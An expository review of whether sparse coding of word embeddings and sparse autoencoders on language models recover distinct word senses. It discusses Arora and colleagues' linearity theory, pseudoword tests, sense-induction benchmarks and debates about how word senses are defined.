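# Do sparse dictionaries separate the senses of a word? Evidence from word embeddings and language models

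## Word senses, word vectors and sparse dictionaries

A word sense is one of the meanings of a word. "Tie", for example, can mean a strip of cloth worn round the neck, a match that ends level, or the act of fastening something with string. Readers pick the right meaning from the surrounding words. A language model has to do something equivalent, but it represents each word as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Any information it has about the meaning of "tie" in a given sentence must be somewhere in such vectors.

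People can't interpret a vector of that size by reading its numbers. Sparse coding methods rewrite each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, whose entries are directions in space rather than definitions. The aim is for single entries to make sense to a person even though single numbers do not. If this works for words, there might be one entry for neckwear and another for drawn matches, two senses of "tie". Researchers have looked for such entries in the word vectors of the 2010s and in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In 2025 and 2026, they also looked for them using sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that break down a language model's internal vectors in the same way.

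### Senses and their boundaries

Linguists call it homonymy when unrelated meanings share a spelling, as with the "bank" that holds money and the "bank" of a river, and polysemy when the meanings are related. "Tie" is mostly polysemy, since a necktie is something one ties and a drawn match leaves two sides bound together, though few speakers feel the second link. Work on language models tends to call any word with several meanings polysemous, even when the meanings are unrelated.

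The usual reference list of senses is WordNet, a lexical database that began at Princeton University. It lists the senses of English words, each with a short definition and often an example sentence. Word sense disambiguation assigns each use of a word to a sense from such a list. Word sense induction groups the uses by meaning without a list.

People have long disagreed about whether such lists describe anything real. At a 1994 workshop, the lexicographer Sue Atkins responded to a discussion that assumed discrete senses by saying "I don't believe in word senses". Kilgarriff (2008) argued for her view in *I don't believe in word senses*, a paper first published in 1997. Context selects between the two meanings of "bank". But when one person oils a bike and another dries hers off, the context only highlights different parts of a single meaning, the chain in one case and the frame and saddle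 in the other. One of the better linguistic tests for telling these situations apart forces two readings into a single sentence. Except as a joke, "The captain wanted a tie and so did the groom" cannot mean that the captain wanted a draw and the groom wanted neckwear, so "tie" is ambiguous between the two.

Kilgarriff argued that the tests work in cases that are already clear and offer little help in doubtful ones. For example, intuitions waver on whether the beans one plants and the beans one cooks are the same sense of "bean". He took that example, and others like it, from a comparison of four learners' dictionaries whose editors had divided the words differently. His own account starts from what lexicographers do. They call up lines of text that contain the word, sort the lines into clusters, work out what holds each cluster together and write a definition for it. How finely they sort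 depends on who will use the dictionary, so he concluded that word senses "exist only relative to a task". In a companion paper, *What is word sense disambiguation good for?*, he added that there is no prior reason to expect a published dictionary's senses to suit any particular piece of language software. An editor could defend treating fastening a parcel and making a knot as one sense of "tie" or as two.

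Some later annotation work replaces the yes-or-no question with a graded scale. In *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021), crowd workers saw a word in two contexts and moved a slider between "completely different" and "completely the same" meaning. The researchers converted the slider's position to a score out of 100. *DWUG* (2021) contains 100,000 graded human judgements in four languages. Such a scale can show how close two uses of "tie" are in meaning, but it doesn't set a boundary between one sense and the next.

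In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had three professional lexicographers independently choose a WordNet sense for each of 363 words in context. All three chose the same sense for 35.5% of the words. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.537. One sentence, about a court ruling, said there was no "evidence" that passion had driven the jury; two lexicographers chose the everyday sense of "evidence" and the third chose WordNet's separate legal sense. When the researchers regraded the same answers with a coarser list, which merges near-duplicate senses like these, full agreement rose to 63.1% and kappa to 0.740. Part of the rise is automatic, since merging senses can remove disagreements but not create them. However, randomly merging senses into groups of the same sizes raised kappa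 by only 0.093 on average, compared with 0.203 for the real coarse list.

These figures are for hard cases. The 363 items were selected from a benchmark of 4,917 because most of a panel of GPT-5.5 variants disagreed with the existing label, so agreement would be higher on ordinary text. The coarse list belongs to Glite, the company that employs most of the authors, but three public lists also raised kappa, to between 0.575 and 0.683.

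If a sparse dictionary does not separate two neighbouring WordNet senses of "tie", it may be missing a distinction that lexicographers do not reliably draw either, which limits what the failure can prove. This objection applies much less to tests on clearly different meanings, such as a necktie and a drawn match.

### One vector per word, or one per use

A static embedding is a vector for a word that stays the same in every sentence. The best-known methods of producing static embeddings are word2vec (Google, 2013) and GloVe (Stanford, 2014), which both learn from which words occur near each other. "Shoe" and "jacket" occur near similar words, so they end up with similar vectors. "Tie" occurs in several kinds of context, such as jackets, penalty shoot-outs and rope, but it gets only one vector, so any information in that vector about the separate senses is blended together. In *Linear Algebraic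 Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) used "tie" as their example and argued that the blend is a weighted sum of the vectors the senses would have had if each had its own spelling.

A contextual embedding is the vector that a language model computes for a word in a particular sentence, at a particular layer. Before the first layer, "tie" has the same vector everywhere, apart from information about its position. Each layer then mixes in information from other words, so after a few layers "tie" has different vectors in a wedding report and a football report. A single vector no longer has to represent every sense of the word. But two sentences differ in topic, grammar and much else besides the sense of one word, and any of these could account for the difference between the vectors.

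There is little doubt that current models can tell word senses apart in their behaviour. When Philippov and colleagues gave the best models a word in context and WordNet's candidate senses, the models picked the right sense about 95% of the time. Choosing from a list is easier than producing a sense unaided, but a model with no information about senses could not score that high. This result doesn't show whether a sparse dictionary sorts that information into separate entries, and researchers often train such dictionaries on much smaller and older models than these.

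### Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding approximates a vector x by a weighted sum:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ = Σ aᵢdᵢ

The dᵢ are the dictionary entries, each a direction in the same space as x, written as a vector of length one. The aᵢ are the weights, and for any x nearly all of them are zero. The dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions. People write about far more than 300 subjects, but a space of 300 dimensions has room for only 300 directions at right angles to one another. Many more fit if the directions may overlap slightly.

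When a dictionary has more entries than the vectors have dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write the vector of "tie" as a weighted sum of entries, most of them meaningless. Allowing only a few nonzero weights narrows the choice. Arora and colleagues fixed the size m of the dictionary and the largest number k of entries that any word could use, then looked for the entries and weights that gave the smallest total squared error over the whole vocabulary. The procedure alternates between solving for the weights with the entries fixed and improving the entries with the weights fixed. If k were 1, this would be ordinary clustering, with each word in one group. A larger k lets "tie" belong to both a clothing group and a sports group. The entries of a dictionary learned in this classical way are called atoms, and Arora and colleagues named theirs, about 2,000 of them, "discourse atoms".

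A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, pursues the same decomposition with a neural network. *LatentDiff* (2026), a paper on comparing image collections, accordingly classes it as a form of sparse dictionary learning. An SAE has one hidden layer, much wider than its input. In the version that Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, with the letters simplified, the encoder computes the weights and the decoder rebuilds the vector:

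a = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Da + b

E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and training sets all four. The columns of D are the directions dᵢ, so the second line is the weighted sum from before with a constant added. A feature is a hidden unit together with its direction, and the weight aᵢ is the feature's activation. A word's top feature in a given sentence is the one with the highest activation on that word. By default, Minegishi and colleagues used 32 times as many features as dimensions. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has vectors of 768 numbers, so it gets 24,576 features.

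Training minimises a loss with two parts:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The L1 norm ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the activations, so every active feature adds to the loss, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, as *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a wide autoencoder could assign one feature to each dimension of its input, leave all the others at zero, and reconstruct the input perfectly while revealing nothing. Even with the penalty, the autoencoder could reduce it without becoming sparser by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the columns of D to compensate. Minegishi and colleagues therefore constrain the length of the columns.

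The function σ decides which features are active, and three choices are common.

- ReLU replaces every negative value with zero.
- TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active features directly.
- JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and passes larger values through unchanged.

An SAE computes its weights in a single pass, whereas classical sparse coding solves a small optimisation problem for each vector. Their usual inputs also differ, and this matters more for word senses. Arora and colleagues decomposed one vector per word, while an SAE on a language model decomposes one vector per occurrence, so "tie" can activate different features in different sentences. Neither method's objective includes a term for meaning, so if entries match senses, it is because such entries help rebuild the vectors using only a few entries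 at a time.

### Polysemous words and polysemantic units

The terms "polysemous", which describes words with more than one sense, and "polysemantic", which describes units in a network, are often confused. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a polysemantic neuron as one that fires on "seemingly unrelated inputs". For example, a neuron that responded to tax law and to the names of cats would be polysemantic even if no ambiguous word were involved. Researchers introduced SAEs largely to replace such neurons with monosemantic features, which each respond to one thing.

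A unit that fires on "bank" in sentences about money and in sentences about rivers is polysemantic if we count the meanings it responds to, but it responds to only one word form. Both descriptions are correct. Minegishi and colleagues distinguish "polysemous" from "polysemantic" in a footnote, but they also suggest that polysemous words are a natural source of polysemantic activations, and on that basis they use words to judge how well SAEs separate what neurons mix. A feature that responds about equally to two senses of a word is sense-blind. Their approach is reasonable as long as one remembers that an SAE full of sense-blind features has failed to separate meanings but may still have found good features for word forms.

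### What "recovering the senses" could mean

The claim that a dictionary recovers the senses of a word can mean at least four different things:

1. Different senses activate different entries. "Tie" in a wedding report and "tie" in a football report do not activate the same one.
2. The same sense activates the same entry, in one wedding report after another.
3. Related words share the entry, so that whatever is active for the necktie is also active for "shoe" and "jacket".
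4. The model uses the entry: a change to its activation changes what the model goes on to compute or predict.

A dictionary can meet some of these conditions and fail badly on others. If one feature fires on every "tie", each sense consistently activates the same feature, but that feature doesn't distinguish the senses. If each sentence has its own feature, different senses never share a feature, but neither do two uses of the garment sense in different wedding reports. Separate features for the garment and the result that fire only on "tie" would distinguish the two senses consistently, but they wouldn't capture how the garment relates to a jacket. Any of these features could also have no effect on the model's output, because an SAE learns to reconstruct vectors, and some of what a vector contains may not affect that output.

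No single study tests all four. Arora and colleagues focus on sharing, since they identify an atom with the clothing sense of "tie" through its link to "shoe" and "jacket". A static vector has no sentence context, so deciding which atom fits a particular use of "tie" takes an extra step. PS-Eval, the benchmark that Minegishi and colleagues built from pairs of sentences, measures whether the top feature changes when a word's meaning changes and stays the same when it does not. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, so the scores cannot show whether a different word, such as "jacket", would activate the same feature. Minegishi and colleagues study how the model uses a feature with a separate method, the logit lens, which translates a vector from the middle of the model into the words it makes most likely. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* focuses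 on behaviour and relates features to how likely the model is to produce a singular or a plural verb, but it studies grammatical number, and a feature for plurals is not evidence about the senses of "tie".

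## Theory: why a word's vector should be a weighted sum of its sense vectors

The weighted sum that Arora and colleagues propose for "tie" rests on an imaginary experiment, in which someone goes through a whole corpus, relabels each "tie" as tie1 for neckwear, tie2 for a drawn match and so on, and trains a separate vector for each label. In symbols, with no negative weights, the claim is

v_tie ≈ α₁v_tie1 + α₂v_tie2 + α₃v_tie3 + …

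They call this the Linearity Assertion. It is surprising because GloVe and word2vec find their vectors by minimising functions that are not linear in the word counts, which could combine the senses in ways other than a weighted sum. To explain the linearity, they analysed a simple model of how text is generated. The vectors that GloVe and word2vec produce are, in effect, estimates of that model's parameters.

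### Text as a random walk through topics

The model represents the topic at each point in a text as a vector c in the same space as the word vectors. The topic drifts slowly in a random walk, and the model generates a few words at each step. The probability of generating word w is proportional to exp(c·v_w), where v_w is the word's vector. The inner product c·v_w is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. If the inner product is 5 for "jacket" and 1 for "penalty", then "jacket" is e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely to appear as "penalty".

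For their theorems, Arora and colleagues considered one window of n words at a time. The topic c comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, which describes how common the various topics are. Given c, each word in the window is an independent draw:

Pr[w | c] = exp(c·v_w) / Z_c

Z_c is a sum over the vocabulary that makes the probabilities add up to one. They also assumed that Z_c is roughly a constant times exp(‖c‖²), which they justified informally by treating the word vectors as random. The model ignores grammar and word order, so words in a window are related only through their shared topic.

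Theorem 1 relates a word's vector to the words that appear near it. If we average the word vectors in each window that contains w, and then average those averages, multiplying the result by a matrix A gives approximately v_w. The matrix is the same for every word.

The proof compares two guesses about the topic. Someone who knows only that a window contains w should guess (Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹v_w, by Bayes' rule, where I is the identity matrix. Someone who can see all n words should guess (Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ times the sum of their vectors. On average, over all the windows that contain w, the better-informed guesses must equal the less-informed one. Solving for v_w gives

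A = n(Σ⁻¹ + 2I)(Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹

In practice, A gives less weight to the directions of very common words, which appear in windows regardless of topic. Arora and colleagues grouped 1,000 Wikipedia windows containing "access" into five clusters. The words nearest the centre of one cluster were "and", "a", "to" and "the". After they applied A to the centre, the nearest words were "access", "accessible", "allowing" and "provide".

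They tested the theorem by learning A from two thirds of the vocabulary and predicting the GloVe vectors of the remaining third. They scored the predictions by cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average cosine was 0.94 with 250,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and 0.96 with a million. The raw context averages, without A, scored only about 0.58. This is good evidence for a linear link between words and their contexts, because A was learned without the words it predicted, but the test did not involve senses.

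### From contexts to senses

Theorem 2 needs little more than arithmetic. Suppose w has two senses that occur f₁ and f₂ times. Of the windows that contain w, a share f₁/(f₁+f₂) use the first sense. By Theorem 1, the average of those windows, after multiplication by A, approaches v₁, the vector that this sense would have had on its own. The other windows lead to v₂ in the same way. The average over all the windows is the average of the two groups, weighted by their sizes, and a linear map preserves the weighting:

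v_w ≈ αv₁ + βv₂, where α = f₁/(f₁+f₂) and β = f₂/(f₁+f₂)

Suppose that 90% of the uses of "tie" meant neckwear and 10% meant a drawn match. The word's vector would be about 0.9v₁ + 0.1v₂, where v₁ is the vector for the neckwear sense and v₂ is the vector for the match sense. If v₁ and v₂ have length one and are at right angles, the weighted sum has length √(0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.906. Its cosine with v₁ is then 0.9/0.906 ≈ 0.99, and its cosine with v₂ is 0.1/0.906 ≈ 0.11. If the two senses were equally common, both cosines would be 0.71.

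A cosine of 0.11 is hard to distinguish from the cosine between two random word vectors. Mu, Bhat and Viswanath (2016) found in *Geometry of Polysemy* that random pairs of word2vec vectors had an average cosine of 0.134, with a standard deviation of 0.072. The rare sense also contributes only 1.2% of the blend's squared length, while even the best result in the test of Theorem 1, a cosine of 0.96, leaves about 8% unexplained. Because that error is spread over hundreds of directions, the rare sense might still be detectable if the direction of v₂ were already known, but finding that direction is much harder.

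### The logarithm in the first version

The first version of Arora and colleagues' paper, posted in January 2016, gave rare senses much larger weights. It used pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would by chance.

Suppose "referee" occurs near the match sense of "tie" 100 times as often as chance, and never near the neckwear sense. The match sense makes up a tenth of all uses, so "referee" occurs near "tie" as a whole 10 times as often as chance. The ratio has fallen by 90%, but its natural logarithm has only halved, from 4.6 to 2.3. A vector trained to reproduce the logarithms therefore keeps much more of the rare sense than its share of the text would suggest. With r as the frequency of the second sense divided by that of the first, the 2016 result was

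v_w ≈ (1 − ε₁ log(1 + r))v₁ + (1 − ε₂ log(1 + 1/r))v₂

where ε₁ and ε₂ are small constants. In the example, the two logarithms are about 0.105 and 2.3. If both constants were 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the weights would be 0.99 and 0.77 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. Arora and colleagues thought at the time that the logarithm was key to the method's success, because it gave less frequent senses more than their proportional weight.

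In the version that Arora and colleagues published in 2018, Theorem 2 uses plain frequencies, but a passage about the experiments still mentions a logarithmic term, which looks like a leftover from the earlier derivation. Anyone who relies on that passage will expect rare senses to contribute much more to a word's vector than the theorem implies.

Neither derivation is exact. The 2016 argument requires that the two senses have vectors at right angles and that no other word occurs near both. The 2018 proof applies Theorem 1 to the ambiguous word and to each of its senses, but the model cannot hold exactly for all three. If each sense follows the emission rule, the probability of the ambiguous word is proportional to exp(c·v₁) + exp(c·v₂), and no single vector v makes exp(c·v) equal to that sum for every topic c. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how well a weighted sum describes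 the vectors that GloVe and word2vec produce.

### Merging words on purpose

Arora and colleagues tested the theory on artificial ambiguous words, whose senses are known. They trained vectors on Wikipedia, picked random pairs of words, and replaced every occurrence of either word in a pair with a new token, called a pseudoword. They then trained vectors for the pseudowords, holding the other vectors fixed, and compared the pseudoword vectors with the weighted sums that the theory predicts. They did this with GloVe and with SN, their own method, which is derived from the random-walk model.

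| Pairs merged | GloVe, cosine | SN, cosine | GloVe, relative error | SN, relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 30,000 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The prediction is good with 10 pairs and noticeably worse with 30,000, but it is still far better than chance even though 60,000 words have been merged. For comparison, the whole vocabulary in the 2016 version was 68,430 words.

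The strength of this design is that the right answer is known, because each half of a pseudoword had its own vector before the merger. Its weakness is that an average cosine reveals little about rare senses. In the 90/10 example, a prediction that left out the rare sense would still have a cosine of 0.99 with the blend. The scores also cannot be used to choose between the two formulas. The vector with weights 0.9 and 0.1 and the vector with weights 0.99 and 0.77 have a cosine of 0.85 with each other, which is within the range of the measured fits.

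Mu and colleagues had already questioned the claim in October 2016, when the published evidence was a single pseudoword made from two random words. They repeated the experiment with word2vec, creating up to 5,000 pseudowords at once and merging between two and five words into each. The fit worsened fairly quickly as the number of pseudowords grew, and they concluded that the linear hypothesis was "fragile". They blamed the assumption that no other word occurs near more than one of the merged words, which becomes less plausible as more words are merged. They argued that real language resembles the case with many pseudowords. By their count, WordNet lists 26,896 English words with more than one sense, and the sparse coding that Arora and colleagues build on the claim covers the whole vocabulary at once.

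The results in the 2018 table partly answer this criticism. They confirm that the fit gets worse, but GloVe's cosine does not fall at 1,000 pairs. The choice of words may explain part of the difference. Mu and colleagues picked words in proportion to their frequency, which favours common words with varied contexts, the words most likely to break the assumption. They also ran each setting only once. The 2018 proof no longer needs the assumption, but the fit declines in both experiments, so interactions between ambiguous words evidently still matter in practice.

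Another limit would remain even with more pairs. Two random words, such as "monastery" and "phd", imitate a homonym like "bank" well but a word with related senses poorly. Texts about planting beans and cooking beans share many words, so the vectors for these two senses of "bean" would lie close together. Any weighted average of two nearby vectors is near both, so a linear prediction would do well almost automatically, and separating the senses would be much harder than with "bank".

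### Real words and their WordNet senses

A full test on real words would require people to label senses by hand throughout a large corpus. Arora and colleagues instead ran an easier test on words from SemEval-2010, a shared task on word sense induction that covered 50 nouns and 50 verbs. They computed a vector for each WordNet sense from WordNet's own text about that sense, using the linear map from Theorem 1. Then they measured how close each word's ordinary vector came to the span of its sense vectors, the set of all their weighted sums. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the embedding method.

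Mu and colleagues offer a rough baseline. They compared the vector for "typhoon", a word with one meaning, with three-dimensional spans, each built from the words of one sentence. The average cosine was 0.305 for random sentences and 0.693 for sentences about typhoons, though their definition of a context includes the word itself, which probably raises the second figure. The two experiments build their spans differently, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that 0.72–0.76 is well above what unrelated text would give and about what a word with a single meaning gets from text on its own subject.

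So the result supports the idea that a word's vector lies near the texts that explain its senses, but it is weak evidence about how the senses combine. The span includes sums with negative weights, which the Linearity Assertion rules out, and the test doesn't check whether the weights match the frequencies. Words with many listed senses also have an advantage, since adding a vector to a span never moves the span farther from the word's vector. The main problem is that different vectors can have the same span. For example, v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂ span the same plane as v₁ and v₂, though neither is the vector of a sense.

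### One equation with too many solutions

Even if the Linearity Assertion held perfectly, it would not be enough to find the senses of "tie". Take the example again, v_tie = 0.9v₁ + 0.1v₂, and choose any vector u at all. Then

0.9(v₁ + u) + 0.1(v₂ − 9u) = 0.9v₁ + 0.1v₂

The new pair of "senses" fits exactly as well as the real pair. Infinitely many pairs do, even if we know the weights, which in practice we don't. The vector of "tie" alone is therefore not enough to identify the real pair.

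One solution, used by Mu and colleagues, is to go back to the sentences and represent each one by the subspace spanned by the three main directions among its word vectors. The subspaces for sentences in which "crane" means a machine nearly meet along one line, and those for sentences about the bird nearly meet along another. The method assigns each use of a word to the closest line. The lines are poor sense vectors because almost all of them point the same way. Across 2,000 words, the average cosine between two random lines was 0.889. After sorting the sentences, Mu and colleagues trained separate vectors for the senses. *Topology of Word Embeddings* (2020) describes a different geometry, in which ambiguous words are singular points of a "pinched manifold", places where an otherwise smooth surface has been pinched together.

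Arora and colleagues also used only the word vectors, but solved for all the words together. In the random-walk model, a clothing topic is a direction with a high inner product with "shoe", "jacket" and the neckwear sense of "tie", so it can stand in for the unknown neckwear vector. *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017) makes the same point with "tie" and "bow", whose clothing senses should both lie close to a single clothing atom. Although u could be anything if it only had to help rebuild "tie", a direction that also has to help rebuild the vectors of "bow", "shoe" and "jacket" is far more constrained. Keeping the number of atoms much smaller than the number of words forces words to share atoms in this way.

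No theorem in the paper guarantees that the shared directions will match senses; Arora and colleagues only hope that they will. They treat a topic as a small region of the space. Two directions with an inner product above 0.85 tend to look alike to people, while those below 0.5 look quite different. Atoms are also coarser than senses. Tying a shoelace and wearing a tie could both draw on the clothing atom, in which case the dictionary would not separate them. Mu and colleagues objected that any fixed set of atoms limits which senses the method can find, and gave the example of "air" in "you're on the air", meaning a live broadcast.

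## Sense induction with about 2,000 shared atoms

Arora and colleagues used their own SN method to train 300-dimensional word vectors on three billion tokens of Wikipedia text, then learned their dictionary from the roughly 60,000 vectors alone. Older methods of word sense induction went back to the text for each word, such as "tie", and clustered the words found around it. This took far longer and left the senses of different words unconnected.

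In 2012 Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell built sparse, non-negative word vectors so that people could interpret single dimensions. In 2015 Manaal Faruqui and colleagues converted existing word vectors into longer, sparse ones for use in language software. According to Arora and colleagues, nobody before them had used sparse coding of word vectors to study words with several meanings.

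### Learning the atoms

Arora and colleagues used k-SVD, an algorithm that alternates between choosing each word's atoms and updating the atoms themselves. They allowed each word at most five atoms. Programs usually choose these greedily. They take the atom that best matches the word's vector, subtract its contribution, and repeat the search on what is left. They then update the atoms one at a time. To update a clothing atom, for example, the algorithm takes the vectors of all the words that currently use it and subtracts the contributions of their other atoms. A singular value decomposition then gives the single direction that best fits the remainders, along with the atom's new weight in each word.

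Repeating the two steps lowers the reconstruction error but may not find the best possible dictionary, and the result can depend on the random initial atoms. Arora and colleagues used this dependence to choose the size of the dictionary. They ran k-SVD several times from different random starts and found that a large fraction of the atoms in one dictionary had a very close match in another. After they pooled the dictionaries and merged the duplicates, about 2,000 atoms remained, while two unrelated dictionaries would have given nearly twice as many. This stability, which sparse autoencoders often lack, is good evidence that the atoms reflect structure in the vectors, though that structure could be topics rather than senses.

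Arora and colleagues chose the limit of five atoms per word by trial and error. They also tried giving common words more atoms than rare ones, since common words tend to have more senses, but this worked no better. A word with one meaning therefore gets as many atoms as "spring", and most of them must describe something other than its senses. Each atom is used for about 150 words on average. They discarded around 100 atoms that looked meaningless because a great many words used them or no word was close to them.

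### The atoms of "tie" and "spring"

People interpret an atom by looking at the words whose vectors are closest to it. The table lists the first three words for each atom of "tie" and "spring", with a rough label for its subject.

| Word | Nearest words | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| tie | trousers, blouse, waistcoat | clothing |
| tie | season, teams, winning | league sport |
| tie | scoreline, goalless, equaliser | match results |
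| tie | wires, cables, wiring | electrical wiring |
| tie | operatic, soprano, mezzo | opera singers |
| spring | beginning, until, months | dates |
| spring | dampers, brakes, suspension | vehicle suspension |
| spring | flower, flowers, flowering | plants |
| spring | creek, brook, river | streams |
| spring | humid, winters, summers | weather |

The clothing atom is the kind of direction Arora and colleagues hoped to find based on their theory, one that "tie" shares with "trousers" and "blouse". Two atoms are about sport. Arora and colleagues warn that the last atom or two are often mistakes, and the opera atom clearly is one. The wiring atom is harder to judge because people do tie cables together. No atom is about knots or string, so the fastening sense has no good match.

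"Spring" has an atom for the metal coil and one for the source of a stream. Two others, for dates and weather, relate to the season. A fifth, for plants, may partly relate to the season too, since many plants flower in spring. The verb meaning "to jump" has no atom. A sense can therefore have several atoms or none, and some atoms match no sense of the word.

The dictionary's level of detail is also adjustable. Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding to the atoms themselves, representing each atom with at most two of 200 "meta-atoms". The biochemistry atom became roughly the sum of a biology meta-atom and a chemistry meta-atom. This fits Kilgarriff's view that how finely one divides meanings depends on the purpose, and it means 2,000 is not a count of the senses in English.

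The atoms can still reveal senses that a hand-made list lacks. To find example sentences for "ring", Arora and colleagues took the atoms of "ring" and of its inflected forms, such as "rings", usually 10 to 20 per word. They then looked for sentences whose main directions lay close to one of these atoms. The top seven included a ringing phone, an emerald ring, a wrestler's ring name and a "commutative ring" from algebra. WordNet did not list the algebraic sense.

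### Using the sentence to choose an atom

To interpret a particular use of "tie", Arora and colleagues combined its atoms with the text around it, using Bayes' rule. If a is an atom, w the word and c the surrounding text, then

p(a | w, c) ∝ p(a | w) · p(a | c) / p(a)

The rule assumes that the word and the text are independent once the atom is known. The first factor, p(a | w), comes from the atom's weight in the word's vector, since by Theorem 2 these weights should follow the frequencies of the senses. The second comes from the random-walk model and is proportional to exp(v_a·v_c), where v_c is an average of the text's word vectors, with less weight on common words. Both factors include how common the atom is overall, so the formula divides by p(a), estimated from random texts, to avoid counting this twice.

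Suppose that "tie" has only two atoms, one for clothing with probability 0.6 and one for match results with probability 0.4. A sentence about a late equaliser might make the match atom ten times as probable as the clothing atom, and the match atom might be twice as common overall. The odds for the match atom are then (0.4/0.6) × 10/2 ≈ 3.3, which is a probability of about 77%.

Arora and colleagues represented each use of a word by the average of its atoms, weighted by these probabilities, rather than by the most probable atom alone. This reduces the problem of one sense having several atoms. For example, two football reports may divide their probability differently between the league atom and the match atom, but their averages can still be close.

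They first tested these vectors on the texts from SemEval-2010's induction task. They sorted the vectors for each word into a fixed number of clusters and compared the clusters with human labels. The V-measure is high when each cluster contains one sense and each sense stays in one cluster. The F-score is based on pairs of texts and rises when two texts that share a sense are in the same cluster. More clusters tend to raise the V-measure and lower the F-score. A method that puts everything into one cluster gets a V-measure of zero, but can get a good F-score if one sense dominates.

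With five clusters per word, the method had a V-measure of 11.5 and an F-score of 46.4, both out of 100. Mu and colleagues' subspace method had a higher V-measure and a lower F-score with the same number of clusters. Arora and colleagues also reported that their method outperformed two older ones that train several vectors for each word. The atoms were competitive, but a V-measure of 11.5 is far from a clean separation of senses. This test comes closest to measuring whether different senses get different representations and the same sense keeps the same one, but the scores are for clusters of averaged atoms, so they do not show how well any single atom tracks a sense.

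A second test used about 2,000 pairs of words in context, which people had rated for similarity in meaning. The method's similarity scores had a correlation of 0.652 with the ratings, compared with 0.657 for the best competing method, which trained separate sense vectors on a corpus. The method used ready-made vectors, so the small gap supports the claim that ordinary word vectors contain information about senses. However, most of the pairs consist of two different words, and a method can do fairly well on those by measuring how similar the words are in general, whichever sense is in use.

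### The police lineup

Arora and colleagues designed a third test that people could take too. They chose 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses in WordNet, and college students described each sense with eight related words from dictionary entries. The tool sense of "axe" was described as "handle, harvest, cutting, split, tool, wood, battle, chop". The test taker sees a word and 20 of these lists, and must pick out the ones that describe the word's true senses. The rest describe random senses of other words.

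When the algorithm chose four lists out of 20, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses. Random choices would score about 18% and 20% on these two measures. Science and engineering graduate students who were non-native speakers and had used English for seven to ten years scored about the same as the algorithm. Native speakers scored between 75% and 90%.

The 2016 version of the paper reported slightly lower scores for the algorithm, 63% and 70%, and also tested three methods that cluster a graph of related words. These methods did little better than chance. Their clusters were coherent but often had nothing to do with a sense of the word. For example, one cluster for "abstract" was "dog, dogs, breed". The methods were designed to sort web search results, where such a cluster does little harm, so the comparison puts them at a disadvantage. Replacing the SN vectors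 with GloVe vectors lowered the algorithm's precision and recall by less than one percentage point, while using Murphy and colleagues' sparse vectors lowered them by 23 points.

How much of the lineup score comes from the atoms is less clear. For each atom a of the word w, the algorithm ranks the candidate lists L by

score(a, L) = s(a, L) − s̄_atoms(L) + s(w, L) − s̄_words(L)

Here s measures how strongly a vector lines up with the eight words of the list, and each s̄ is the average of s over all the atoms or all the words. The third term, s(w, L), uses the word's whole vector, not its atoms. If the vector of "axe" is close to those of "wood" and "chop", this term alone favours the right list. The published scores do not separate its contribution from that of the atoms.

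The algorithm uses more than five atoms, because it also includes those of the inflected forms, and it picks two lists for each atom. One atom can therefore match two true senses, which raises the score even though the atom has not separated them. The distractors come from other words, so the test never requires a choice between two closely related meanings in a sentence. The lineup is good evidence that a word's vector and its atoms together point to most of the word's meanings, but weak evidence that each meaning has its own atom.

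Arora and colleagues became more cautious in their claims. In the abstract of the 2016 version, they wrote that sparse coding could recover the senses. In the 2018 abstract, they wrote that it "can recover vectors that approximately capture the senses", and in the paper they call the atoms too coarse-grained to stand for the senses themselves. They had also suggested that people building a WordNet for a new language could look through the 20 atoms nearest to a word, because the right atom was often among them when it was not among the nearest five.

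### From atoms to WordNet entries

*Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings*, which shares two authors with the original work, found that senses became repetitive beyond a few thousand atoms. It therefore kept 2,000 coarse atoms and made them more specific afterwards. For each pair of a word and one of its atoms, the procedure looks for a small group of words, including the word itself, that are close to one another and to the atom. For "fox", it separated the television station Fox News from the film company 20th Century Fox. It also separated the "bow" and "onion" senses of a Russian word.

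The researchers used this to build WordNets for French and Russian. They translated each word into English, collected all the WordNet senses of the translations, and scored each candidate on its definition, examples and related words. The French word "dalle", for instance, means a paving slab, but one of its translations is "flag", so the candidates include senses about signal flags. The researchers used the atoms to recover senses that scored too low. If a rejected candidate shared an atom with an accepted one, and the two had similar word groups, they retested the rejected candidate against a lower threshold. They compared the word groups because an atom alone was often too broad. For "dalle", the sense "slab" and a sense about pennants both had atom 892.

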